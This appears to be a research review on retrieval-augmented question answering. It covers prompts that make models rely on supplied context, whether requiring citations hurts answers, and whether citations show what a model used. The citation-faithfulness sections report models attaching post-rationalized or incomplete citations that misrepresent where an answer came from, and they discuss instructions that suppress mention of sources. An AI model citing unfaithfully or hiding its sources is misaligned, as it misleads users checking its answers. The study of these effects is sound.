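Adding "based on the given text" to the question cut text-davinci-003's reliance on memory by more than half, and the opinion-based prompt cut it by more than two thirds. With accurate, unaltered passages, the share of replies containing the right answer fell only slightly, from 92.1 percent under the ordinary prompt to 91.3 percent under the opinion-based one.

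Zhou and colleagues also report a larger fall, from 35.2 to 3.0 percent, but that prompt included worked examples in which the model follows a false passage. Adding the examples to the ordinary prompt lowered the ratio to 7.0 percent, so most of the fall didn't depend on naming Bob. The wording also had less effect on another task, identifying how two people or organisations in a passage are related. There the opinion-based prompt lowered text-davinci-003's ratio only from 22.5 to 20.5 percent, and the attributed prompt raised it to 24.6.

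### The opinion prompt on newer models

Two studies from 2025 tried the opinion prompt on later models and found smaller benefits. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) built a software library for checking whether an assistant declines to answer when its documents lack the answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pensions, health insurance and driving rules. For each question, they removed the entry containing the answer from the knowledge base, so the model should always have declined.

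They compared three system prompts. The basic prompt told the model to cite a fact, or to write "no citation" if it found none. The conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context and otherwise say "I don't know". The opinion-based prompt told it to treat the context as what someone believes. When the system retrieved the five closest entries, GPT-4o declined 40.2 percent of questions under the basic prompt, 38.4 percent under the opinion-based prompt and 60.7 percent under the conservative prompt. With the whole remaining knowledge base in the input, it declined 26.6, 32.0 and 49.2 percent, respectively. Declining was usually the better choice, because at most about a third of GPT-4o's answers were acceptable under any of these prompts.

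On GPT-4o, presenting the context as an opinion helped little, while a plain instruction to use only the context helped considerably. The experiment only approximately repeats the 2023 test. The 2023 template put the passage in quotation marks and ended the question with "in Bob's opinion", whereas Foo and colleagues described an unnamed "someone" in the system message and left the question unchanged. All three of their prompts also asked for citations, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a prompt forbids them.

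In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reran the 2023 prompts on three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using four sets of questions. Compared with supplying the context alone, the opinion-plus-instruction prompt raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, by 2.6 points on average across all 12. The largest gain was 7.9 points, for Llama on recent news questions. The exception was Mistral, which lost 0.9 points on the same set. The attributed prompt raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average but was less consistent, ranging from a gain of 9.6 points to a loss of 5.0.

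Zhang and colleagues also looked at why models failed. On altered passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, context-faithful prompting cut errors in which the model stuck to its memory from 16.4 to 9 percent, but errors in which it took the wrong information from the passage rose from 7.1 to 14.1 percent. Prompting a model to rely on its context doesn't necessarily help it read the context correctly.

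### How much the wording matters in 2026

Instructions about which source to trust still have large effects, even though the Bob template may have lost much of its advantage. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested such instructions on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. Each question came with a true passage, a false one, or one that lacked the answer. A baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted. The Verify prompt told the model to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or abstain.

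For events before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 repeated the false passage's answer 42.7 percent of the time under the baseline prompt and 74.8 percent under Verify. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 33.9 to 87.0 percent. When the passage was true, Verify reduced GPT-5.1's correct answers from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, mostly because the model abstained. One question asked which caucus two members of the US Congress had tried to form in 2021. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whichever passage it saw. Under Verify, it answered "Freedom First Caucus" when given the false passage, which contained that name, and abstained when given the true one.

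Verify combines a check with a rule that the passage takes priority, so Lai and Huang also tested the two separately on 902 questions about events after the cutoffs. The harm came from the priority rule, which made models repeat more false answers when used alone. Adding the check reduced the number again.

The wording had much less effect on GPT-5.1 when questions were about events after its training cutoff. It repeated the false answer about 92 percent of the time under the baseline prompt and 91 percent under Verify. The shop's 30-day limit is like those later events, because the generator probably never saw it in training and knows little that could contradict the policy. The five-day refund promise is different because many shops make the same promise, so the generator may have seen it in training.

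Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, compared the effect of the instruction with that of the passage in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced "Answer the question using the passage" with an instruction to ignore the passage, and separately swapped the passage for an unrelated one. They measured how much each change lowered the log-probability of the words the model had originally written. When passages contradicted what the models had memorised, swapping the passage had a median of 22 times the effect of reversing the instruction.

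Reversing the instruction still changed the odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one by a factor of about 4 to more than 4,000, depending on the model (1.4 to 8.4 in natural log units). The instruction's effect on the wording of answers was 59 percent smaller when the passage agreed with the model's memory. Both studies therefore suggest that prompt wording matters most when the context and the model's memory disagree.

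### "Use only the context"

Instructions to use only the context can also make models stop answering, which a count of wrong answers alone would not show. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models true statements about the wrong year, place or entity. The shop's March 2024 policy would mislead a customer in October 2025 in the same way. In 29.3 percent of cases, such statements led models away from correct answers they could otherwise give. An instruction to use only applicable context, and otherwise abstain, roughly halved these errors, mainly because the models abstained far more often. It also lowered accuracy when the right statement was present.

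*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. When told to answer only from the context and given three true but irrelevant passages, its model abstained in all 147 runs. With no context and a different system instruction, it answered 83.7 percent of questions correctly. For instance, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory but replied "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages didn't mention the team. In *Know Or Not*, GPT-4o abstained much less often, at rates of 49 to 61 percent with the conservative prompt. The retrieved entries there were close to the topic of the question, which may have made it harder for the model to detect that the answer was missing.

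Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compared a strict and a permissive prompt on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strict prompt restricted answers to the supplied facts and required the model to list the ones it used. The permissive prompt also allowed the model to use its own knowledge. When the prompt contained no facts, answers had an F1 score of 0.299 under the permissive prompt and 0.035 under the strict one. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

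Canedo couldn't measure how much the strict prompt hurt performance when the facts were correct, which is the more useful comparison for a working system. The two prompts produced answers in different formats, and changing how the scoring program handled those formats reversed the result. A test of a suppression instruction would have the same problem, because the instruction is meant to change how answers are written.

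### Would banning "according to" weaken reliance on the context?

How much models from 2023 to 2026 have relied on a source has varied with how the prompt describes it. An instruction not to mention a source could plausibly have a similar effect, since it is also wording about the source. A generator might treat "don't mention the documents" as a hint that the documents don't matter, especially if the developer words the rule loosely. For example, the rule in the "provided documents" thread not to use a document as a reference could mean "don't cite it" or "don't rely on it".

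The ban could also affect the answer by changing the words that the generator writes first. A generator writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If an answer opens with "According to our June 2025 policy", those words are part of the input when the generator chooses between 30 and 60 days, and a ban removes them. However, the sample answers from both 2023 studies contain no such phrase, although the prompts had changed what the models wrote. The phrase therefore isn't necessary for the effect, but it might still help, and neither study compared answers with and without it. Other experiments have tested the related question of whether writing citation markers improves an answer.

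There are also reasons to expect little effect. A suppression instruction leaves the passages in place, and in the experiment by Lee and colleagues the passage mattered far more than the instruction, even when they reversed the instruction. Many prompts that forbid mentioning the context, including LlamaIndex's default, also tell the generator to answer only from it. The ban might even increase reliance on the context, since LlamaIndex's two rules contain the word "context" three times and each mention points the generator to the context. Both this view and the opposite one are speculation.

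It is therefore plausible but unproven that banning mention of the source makes a model rely less on the context. If it does, the results from Lai and Huang and from Lee and colleagues suggest looking first at questions where the documents contradict something the model learned in training. For example, a shop that has just changed a very common policy would be more at risk of wrong answers than one whose terms were always unusual.

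### How to test it directly

A developer could answer the question for one model by testing four prompts: with and without "answer only from the passages", and with and without the ban on mentioning them. A fifth prompt could replace the ban with an irrelevant rule of similar length, such as one against exclamation marks, to check whether any extra rule has the same effect. The passages should include some with altered facts, as in the 2023 conflict test, and some that don't contain the answer. The developer should report correct answers, memorised answers and abstentions separately, so that a rise in abstention isn't mistaken for an improvement.

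The F1 measure can also distort results because it penalises the extra words used to name a source. If the correct answer is "30 days", "You have 30 days" scores 0.67, while "According to our June 2025 returns policy, you have 30 days" scores only 0.31. A ban on mentioning the source would seem to double the model's accuracy just by shortening its answers. Checking whether each reply contains the passage's value or the memorised one, as Zhou and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

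If 11 percent of replies came from memory without the ban and 14 percent with it, the test would also need about 1,900 questions per prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the same questions with every prompt could reduce that number. Zhou and colleagues had 2,773 suitable questions for their largest model, so a test of this size is feasible.

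## Experiments comparing answers with and without citations

Besides tone, developers have a technical reason to leave citations out, because writing them may make the answer worse. A model that has to choose a marker after each sentence might write less coherently or drop facts that it can't easily cite. Several research groups have compared the same model's answers with and without citations, and their results disagree. None of them told a model not to mention its sources, so any conclusion about such instructions is an inference from their results.

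### C²-Cite and the cost of learning to cite

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) the small open model Llama 3 8B on SynSciQA++, a synthetic set of answers with citations, and trained another version without the citations. The version trained with citations scored lower on correctness. They plot the drop but don't state its size in the text, so the finding is only about the direction of the difference.

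Yu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that citation markers disrupt the writing patterns a model learned in its original training. A marker such as "[2]" usually carries no information in the training text. A model chooses each word by giving different amounts of attention to the text so far, and the markers take up some of that attention.

Their remedy, C²-Cite, gives the markers content. Each marker becomes a single token (the unit of text a model reads and writes), and its numerical representation is the average of those of the cited document's *N* tokens:

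marker for document *i* = (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *e_N*) ÷ *N*

As the model writes, a small classifier determines whether a word or a citation comes next. For a citation, the method compares the model's internal state with each document's average and picks the closest match. Training also makes the model attend more to citation markers it has already written, especially recent ones.

The researchers tested correctness on ELI5, on ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions, and on QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers. Every version in the table cites its sources.

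| Version of Llama 3 8B | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to cite, no fine-tuning | 38.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA++ | 41.2 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| C²-Cite, same data | 48.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| C²-Cite with ordinary markers | 40.9 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| C²-Cite without the extra attention | 46.3 | 10.3 | 12.9 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, C²-Cite raised the average from 22.1 to 24.3, or about 10 percent, but did worse on QAMPARI. The 17.4 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is over Front, a rival model that also cites sources. Neither figure measures how much of the loss caused by citations the method recovers, because neither compares it with the citation-free version.

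The last two rows complicate the explanation because they suggest that attention to markers is not always harmful. In a method that increases this attention, removing the extra attention lowered correctness by 5.2 percent on average, and replacing the document-based markers with ordinary ones lowered it by 21.7 percent. If the explanation is right, the harm comes from attending to markers that carry no information.

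Yu and colleagues also compare attention in an ordinary model and in theirs. In the ordinary model, attention from the sentence after a marker to the sentence before it is weak. They don't show the same comparison for a model trained without citations, so it isn't clear that the markers caused the weak attention.

### Prompting the same model to cite

Most developers prompt a finished model instead of training one. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested seven models this way on 1,000 questions about long documents in English and Chinese. Each model answered once with citations to numbered sentences and once without. The researchers then removed the citation markers so that GPT-4o would judge only the text, which it scored for accuracy and completeness.

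The table shows scores out of 100, without citations and then with them. The summaries are of US government reports.

| Model | All question sets | Summaries | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 → 69.4 | 61.3 → 46.0 | 80.8 → 74.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 → 77.6 | 70.1 → 68.4 | 75.3 → 81.3 |
| GLM-4 | 77.2 → 73.7 | 65.9 → 59.4 | 76.5 → 76.3 |
| Mistral Large | 76.4 → 73.6 | 68.3 → 60.4 | 77.3 → 77.0 |
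| GLM-4 9B | 70.8 → 62.3 | 61.6 → 59.3 | 71.5 → 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5 → 62.0 | 66.9 → 56.3 | 75.3 → 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 52.1 | 62.1 → 49.6 | 64.5 → 64.0 |

Every model did worse overall when it cited sources, though Claude 3 Sonnet lost less than a point and improved on HotpotQA. The average loss across the seven models was 8.1 points on summaries and 1.2 on HotpotQA. This is the best evidence that asking for citations can make answers worse, and it suggests that the effect is largest for long answers.

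However, the prompt that asked for citations also included a worked example, a number before every sentence of the document, and an instruction to wrap each statement in special tags. The plain prompt contained only the document and the question, so the extra material could have caused part of the loss.

Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, found almost no difference in quality between answers with and without citations. They tested five models on six tasks with long documents, including questions about scientific papers, contract analysis and summaries, and included three worked examples in each prompt. With citations, average quality rose from 54.8 to 55.0 for GPT-4 and from 49.2 to 49.5 for GPT-3.5, but fell from 32.5 to 31.5 for Longchat, the only model that did worse.

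Scores on some single tasks changed more than the averages. GPT-3.5, for example, gained six points on the scientific papers and lost four on Natural Questions. These are single runs, and GPT-4 answered at most 100 questions per task, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Five of the six tasks also required only a short answer or a label, so citations had less text to interfere with. On the summaries, where *LongCite* recorded its largest losses, GPT-4 scored 27 with and without citations. But Buchmann and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference text in the same order, and this may miss differences in accuracy or completeness.

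### A 2026 test in which citing mostly helped

In some newer results, answers with citations score much higher. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation from it. They compared answers without citations to answers from three citation methods. The first relied on the prompt alone. A lenient system also corrected slightly wrong quotations, and a strict one made sure that, when quoting, the model could write only words that matched the document.

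| Questions | No citations | Prompt only | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical), single facts | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| ASQA | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields), lists | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summaries | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

The yes-or-no scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, and the others are ROUGE-L. Both can depend on an answer's form as well as its content. Without citations, the score on BioASQ's yes-or-no questions was 38.6, whereas random guessing would usually score nearly 50. The models had the documents, so their answers were probably better than that score implies, and the answers without citations may have been in a form that the metric didn't score properly. The large gains are therefore weak evidence that citing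 makes a model more accurate.

Comparing the three citing methods is more informative. On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, the prompt alone produced citations only 36 percent of the time, while the lenient and strict systems produced them over 90 percent of the time but scored 12 and 18 points lower. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the prompt's higher score because a correct answer without a citation doesn't meet their goal. To a developer who cares only about the answer, the gap looks like a drawback of enforcing citations. However, the lenient and strict systems also restarted failed answers with a more random choice of words, which could have lowered their scores too.

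In *Citekit*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) make the more general claim that citing improves answers, which they credit to the 2023 paper by Gao and colleagues. Their experiments don't test this claim because they compare 11 ways of producing citations but include no version without citations.

### Training on citations can improve answers

*LongCite* also includes a training experiment, and its result is the opposite of *C2-Cite*'s. The researchers had GLM-4 write 44,600 questions and answers about long documents, then add citations to the finished answers. They trained two models on this material and two more on the same questions and answers without the citations.

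Training with citations raised average correctness from 67.6 to 71.7 (6 percent) for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.6 to 70.4 (7 percent) for GLM-4 9B, with gains on all five groups of questions. The improvements of 16 and 28 percent given in the paper's text are for the summaries alone.

Zhang and colleagues read the answers to find out why. They concluded that training with citations made the models better at finding evidence and less likely to invent things. Models trained with citations drew on the whole document, while those trained without them relied mostly on the beginning. The sentence numbers that the citing models had already written may have shown them which parts they had covered.

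That may also explain why the two training experiments disagree. In *LongCite*, a marker such as "[212-215]" points to a place in a long document, which is useful to a model writing a summary. In the ALCE tests that Yu and colleagues used, "[2]" only identifies one of a few short passages. The experiments also differed in their training data and scoring, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

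### Sentence or paragraph markers

If choosing citation markers distracts a model, harder choices should harm its answers more. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty by changing how much text each marker covered. They divided documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models (8 to 120 billion parameters) the 585 English questions from *LongCite*. The models always saw the whole document, and only the numbering changed.

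Moving from the smallest chunks to the best size, usually four to eight sentences, raised citation F1 by 2 to 97 percent, with a median of 40 percent. Citation F1 combines citation recall and precision, and the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. In one example, a model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named a person, Alberic III, and left out the neighbouring sentences that stated the relationship in question. A paragraph-sized chunk included all of them.

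Moving from single sentences to the size with the best citations had little effect on correctness, which changed by between −2.3 and +4.4 percent across models. The largest loss was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.631 to 0.617, and the largest gain was for GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.590 to 0.616.

A developer can therefore choose a chunk size that suits the citations without much risk to the answer. But the models cited sources in every condition, so the comparison would miss any harm from citing that is the same at every chunk size. The models also wrote each answer and its citations together, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether small chunks disrupted the reasoning or only the matching of citations to claims.

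### Possible causes of the loss

When citing makes answers worse, the cause may be that some of the model's attention goes to the citation markers. Other possible reasons are that the model reaches its length limit, leaves out claims that are hard to cite, or is following a format it rarely saw in training.

*C2-Cite* is the only one of these experiments that changed attention directly, and its results fit the idea that empty markers distract a model. The chunk-size experiment suggests that choosing among many markers adds little to the loss in answer quality. *LongCite*'s training result is evidence against a general claim that markers make answers worse, since its models wrote more markers and better answers.

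Length limits probably matter more for quotations than for numbered citations. Yeginbergen and colleagues capped each output at 1,500 tokens and allowed quotations of up to 512 characters. At about four characters per token, ten quotations of the maximum length would use about 1,280 tokens and leave 220 for the answer. A numbered marker uses only a few tokens. The researchers report that the limit left less room for citations, but not whether it cut answers short. Testing that would require running both prompts under several limits and counting the unfinished answers.

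Omissions are harder to detect because an accurate answer can still leave things out. In the shop example, neither policy contains the statement "the boots are past the limit", so the generator has to work it out from the purchase date and the 30-day rule. A model that must cite every statement might give only the rule, which has an obvious source, and leave the customer to do the arithmetic.

In Yeginbergen and colleagues' tests on ASQA, when the model repeatedly failed to produce a valid quotation, the system replaced its whole answer with "Cannot answer using provided documents". This happened on 42 percent of questions under the lenient system and 57 percent under the strict one, but almost never with the prompt alone, which scored 26.7. If those questions scored zero and the rest scored as they did with the prompt alone, the score would fall to about 15.6 under the lenient system and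 11.6 under the strict one. The actual scores were 15.3 and 12.5, so refusals can account for nearly all of the loss.

When nothing enforces citations, models often keep the claim and leave out the citation. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested 18 models and separated wrong answers from correct answers with incomplete citations. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, most models cited too few documents. Even when GPT-5.2 answered such questions from the MuSiQue dataset correctly, it cited only 87 percent of the documents needed. The answers were short, however, so a model couldn't leave out a difficult claim without failing to answer at all.

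A model has more chances to leave something out of a longer answer, which could explain *LongCite*'s losses on summaries. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, likewise found that citing while writing improved precision "at the cost of coverage and speed", but lower coverage could mean fewer citations rather than fewer claims. Counting the distinct claims in answers with and without citations would show whether citing makes models leave claims out.

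The best-supported explanation for the loss under prompting, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is that the citing format differs from the examples the models saw in training. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.1 points in their tests when prompted to cite, but the same base model scored 4.1 points higher when trained to cite than when trained without citations. If they are right, the loss should be smaller in newer models trained to cite. The proprietary models in *LongCite* date from 2024, so a developer choosing a model today may not see the same losses.

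### Dropping the request for citations and adding a ban

These experiments compare prompts like the citing and neutral ones for the boots question, and none of them includes a suppressing prompt.

The results support a modest change. If a shop's assistant cites its sources and its answers seem incomplete, the shop could stop requesting citations and check whether the answers improve. Long summaries might improve considerably, but short factual answers might not improve at all. If the shop still wants citations, it can add them to a finished draft, which leaves the wording unchanged and so avoids making the answer less complete.

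Adding a ban to a prompt that never requested citations can recover little lost quality, because there are few citation markers to remove. The ban might even make answers worse, since the model has to keep avoiding certain phrases as it writes. None of these experiments tested whether removing a document's name from ordinary prose improves an answer.

In *LongCite*, the citing prompt numbered every sentence of the document, which may have contributed to the loss. Forbidding citations while still sending numbered passages would leave that possible cause in place.

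## Experiments on whether citations show what the model used

A suppression instruction hides an answer's origin only to the extent that the missing citations would have revealed it. Citations are poor evidence of that origin if the assistant decides what to write first and then picks citations by looking for matching words. Researchers have tested whether citations show what a model used by altering documents, by altering the model's internal state, and by checking citations against a list of the documents each answer needs. None of them forbade a model to mention its sources, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about suppression instructions, showing how informative the citations were that such an instruction would remove.

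### Planting words in the wrong passage

A model sometimes attaches a citation to an answer it already knew. Such a post-rationalized citation can be correct, so checking it against the document won't show that it was post-rationalized. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) tested for these citations by inserting words that matched the answer in places where they didn't support it.

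They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The 1,444 questions came from Natural Questions, and each came with five short passages from Wikipedia. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question and attaches citations to short spans of its answer. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
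2. The researchers copy the cited span to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it. In this case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same span.

In the *Rocky* example it did, citing the Nixon passage alongside passages 1 and 2. The researchers planted spans in three kinds of passage:

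| Passage that received the span | Cases | Span reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited by the model for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only the cases in which the span reappeared. Wallat and colleagues discarded the other cases because they had no matching statement whose citations they could compare.

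### What the 57 percent measures

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". This figure is the share of cases in which planting a phrase in a relevant passage led the model to cite it. The test doesn't measure what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful, such as citations to a shop's policies, where no phrases have been planted. The figure also excludes the discarded cases, and as a share of all 702 it would be 39 percent.

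A model can wrongly cite a passage because it contains a planted phrase, even if the original citations were correct. The model may well have read the name "Carl Weathers" in passage 1, used it in the answer, and then cited every passage that contained it. The citations would be careless, but the answer would have come from the context, not from memory. The test can't distinguish this behavior from post-rationalization in the strict sense.

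Changing the fact in the cited passage, such as turning "five" working days into "ten" as suggested earlier, would come closer to showing whether the model used the passage. Wallat and colleagues list this as another condition for a faithful citation, but they didn't test it. A model might respond by switching to other evidence or to its memory, and the answer alone wouldn't show which.

Command R+ also follows an unusual procedure under Cohere's prompt. It picks the relevant documents, lists the ones it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with them, so it literally adds the citations after answering. In 820 answers it cited every document it had listed, but in 522 it cited only some of them. A model that writes citations while writing its answer might behave differently.

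The researchers also checked whether the altered passages could support the answers. When the model had cited an altered passage, they gave it that passage alone, and it produced the original span 14 to 21 percent of the time. With the passages it had originally cited, it did so 30 to 43 percent of the time. The gap suggests that most altered passages did not contain the answer. But even 30 to 43 percent is surprisingly low, which the researchers attribute to unstable wording and perhaps some unfaithful citations in the original answers. If a model's output varies this much when the context changes, a test must measure how often its citations would have changed without the planted words.

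### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller open model, and subtracted the citations that would have occurred anyway:

attributable rate = *P*(model cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(model cites the passage | no words planted)

Their prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

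When the planted words went into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the attributable rate was 9 to 15 percent on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3 percent on a set based on web pages. These rates are far below 57 percent, which could be due to differences in the models or in the rules of the experiments. Command R+ could add a citation and keep the old ones, whereas Qwen had to drop one to make room. Khan and Bhuyan also included cases in which the planted words didn't reappear. No experiment has separated these explanations.

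The control showed that the counting method matters for the third kind of passage, which the model had already cited for something else. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 79 to 90 percent of the time, but the rate was 100 percent without the planted words, so they don't explain the high rate. Counting only citations on the matching sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe using this stricter count, so their 55 percent isn't obviously an artefact, but they ran no control that would confirm that it isn't.

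Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

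Khan and Bhuyan point out that some of these citations may be justified. After the planting, the altered passage contains the claim's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. For example, a summary about the Joker that ends in "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to supporting the claim. They did not check by hand how many cases were like this.

### Inside one model's decision to cite

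Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal state of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, at the point where it either adds a citation or doesn't. They used short questions about single facts and paired each with one document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

The prompt came close to instructing the model to cite faithfully. It told the model to use and cite the document if the document contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. It also told the model never to cite information that it didn't get from the document.

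The researchers ran each question twice, once with the supporting document and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They then copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a method called *activation patching*, to see which pieces switched citing on or off. Let *d* be how strongly the model prefers to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, instead of a full stop. The effect of a patch is:

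score = (*d* after the patch − *d* with the unrelated document) ÷ (*d* with the supporting document − *d* with the unrelated document)

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

Whether the model cited depended largely on the name "Uganda". Early in its processing, the model linked the name in the document to the same name in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at that word in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break citing. Many components in later layers then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60 percent of citing, but no single component could produce citing on its own.

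Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's representation of "Kampala" was not among the strongest influences on the citation. One would expect it to be if the citation recorded where "Kampala" came from. They suggest that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites a source, so a correct answer followed by a citation can mislead readers about how the model reached the answer.

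They also changed the strength of the components they had identified:

- Strengthening them by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.
- Reducing them to 60 percent of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of correctness.
- Strengthening them across the whole set of questions produced more correct citations when the document was relevant, but also slightly more unwarranted ones when it wasn't.

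The components seem to control how readily the model cites rather than how carefully. They also had a weak effect on questions that needed several documents. With the components strengthened, the model cited exactly the right documents in 2.4 percent of 6,808 cases, up from 0.1 percent.

The most relevant result for developers who ban citations is that the model could give the same short answer with or without a citation. This is consistent with the idea that a ban can remove the citation without changing how the model uses the document. The evidence is only weak, because the researchers changed the model's internals rather than its instructions.

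The study doesn't fully support its claim that the model cites by matching names. The supporting document both names Uganda and gives its capital, and an unrelated sentence about another country would do neither. Testing a document that mentions Uganda without naming the capital would show whether the model responds to the name or to the answer. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so their claim that citing is separate from answering is a hypothesis. If they are right, the shop's two policies would be hard to cite correctly, because both are about returning unworn goods for a refund and matching names would do little to tell them apart.

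Other evidence suggests that models have more information about their sources than their citations convey. *Context or Knowledge* (October 2026) examined how models reply when asked, after an answer, whether it came from the document or from memory. It links the reply to internal state that the model forms while answering, rather than to a judgment of whether the answer fits what the model already knows. Adjusting this state changed both the reply and which source supplied the answer. This is some reason to think that a model could report its sources better than it does, though it doesn't establish how often such replies are right. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models could identify where an item came from almost perfectly in single trials, but that their accuracy depended on how the conversation was structured.

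### Right answers with missing citations

A customer checking an answer may not care what happened inside the model, as long as the cited document shows whether the answer is right. Buchmann and Gurevych tested this more practical property. Their example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. They call it *response failure* if the model gives a wrong answer such as "1960", which no citation can support, and *citation failure* if it gives the right date but doesn't cite both documents.

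Earlier tests mixed the two, so a model could get a low citation score just for answering badly. Buchmann and Gurevych built a test set, CiteControl, in which every question has a known answer and a known list of the documents needed to verify it, mixed with others to make about 20. This removes the need for an automatic judge. They scored citations only where the answer was correct:

evidence recall = needed documents among the first *k* citations ÷ needed documents

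Here *k* is the number of needed documents plus one, so citing every document does not raise a model's score. A model that answers the Kinshasa question correctly and cites only the report of the coup scores 50 percent.

The table shows six of the 18 models. RepliQA's answers appear word for word in one document. BoolQ-M has yes-or-no questions about invented names, also with one document each. MuSiQue questions require a chain of two to four documents, and NeoQA questions require two invented news articles.

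| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

When one document was enough, every model with more than three billion parameters scored above 95 percent. Answers that required a chain of documents were harder, and larger models didn't always do better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one. GPT-5.2 failed to cite at least one needed document in 504, or about 30 percent, of its correct answers on MuSiQue. Each of those answers still cited something, and most of the citations were right, so a reader could start checking the answer from them but couldn't finish.

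The missing document was usually an early link in the chain, like the one that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. Models were best at citing the document that contained the words of the answer, as one would expect if they partly match words. Most models still cited almost perfectly on BoolQ-M, even though its answers, "yes" and "no", don't point to any particular document. The other documents in that set were random paragraphs from other questions, so the name in the question may have been enough to find the right one, as "Uganda" was for Llama.

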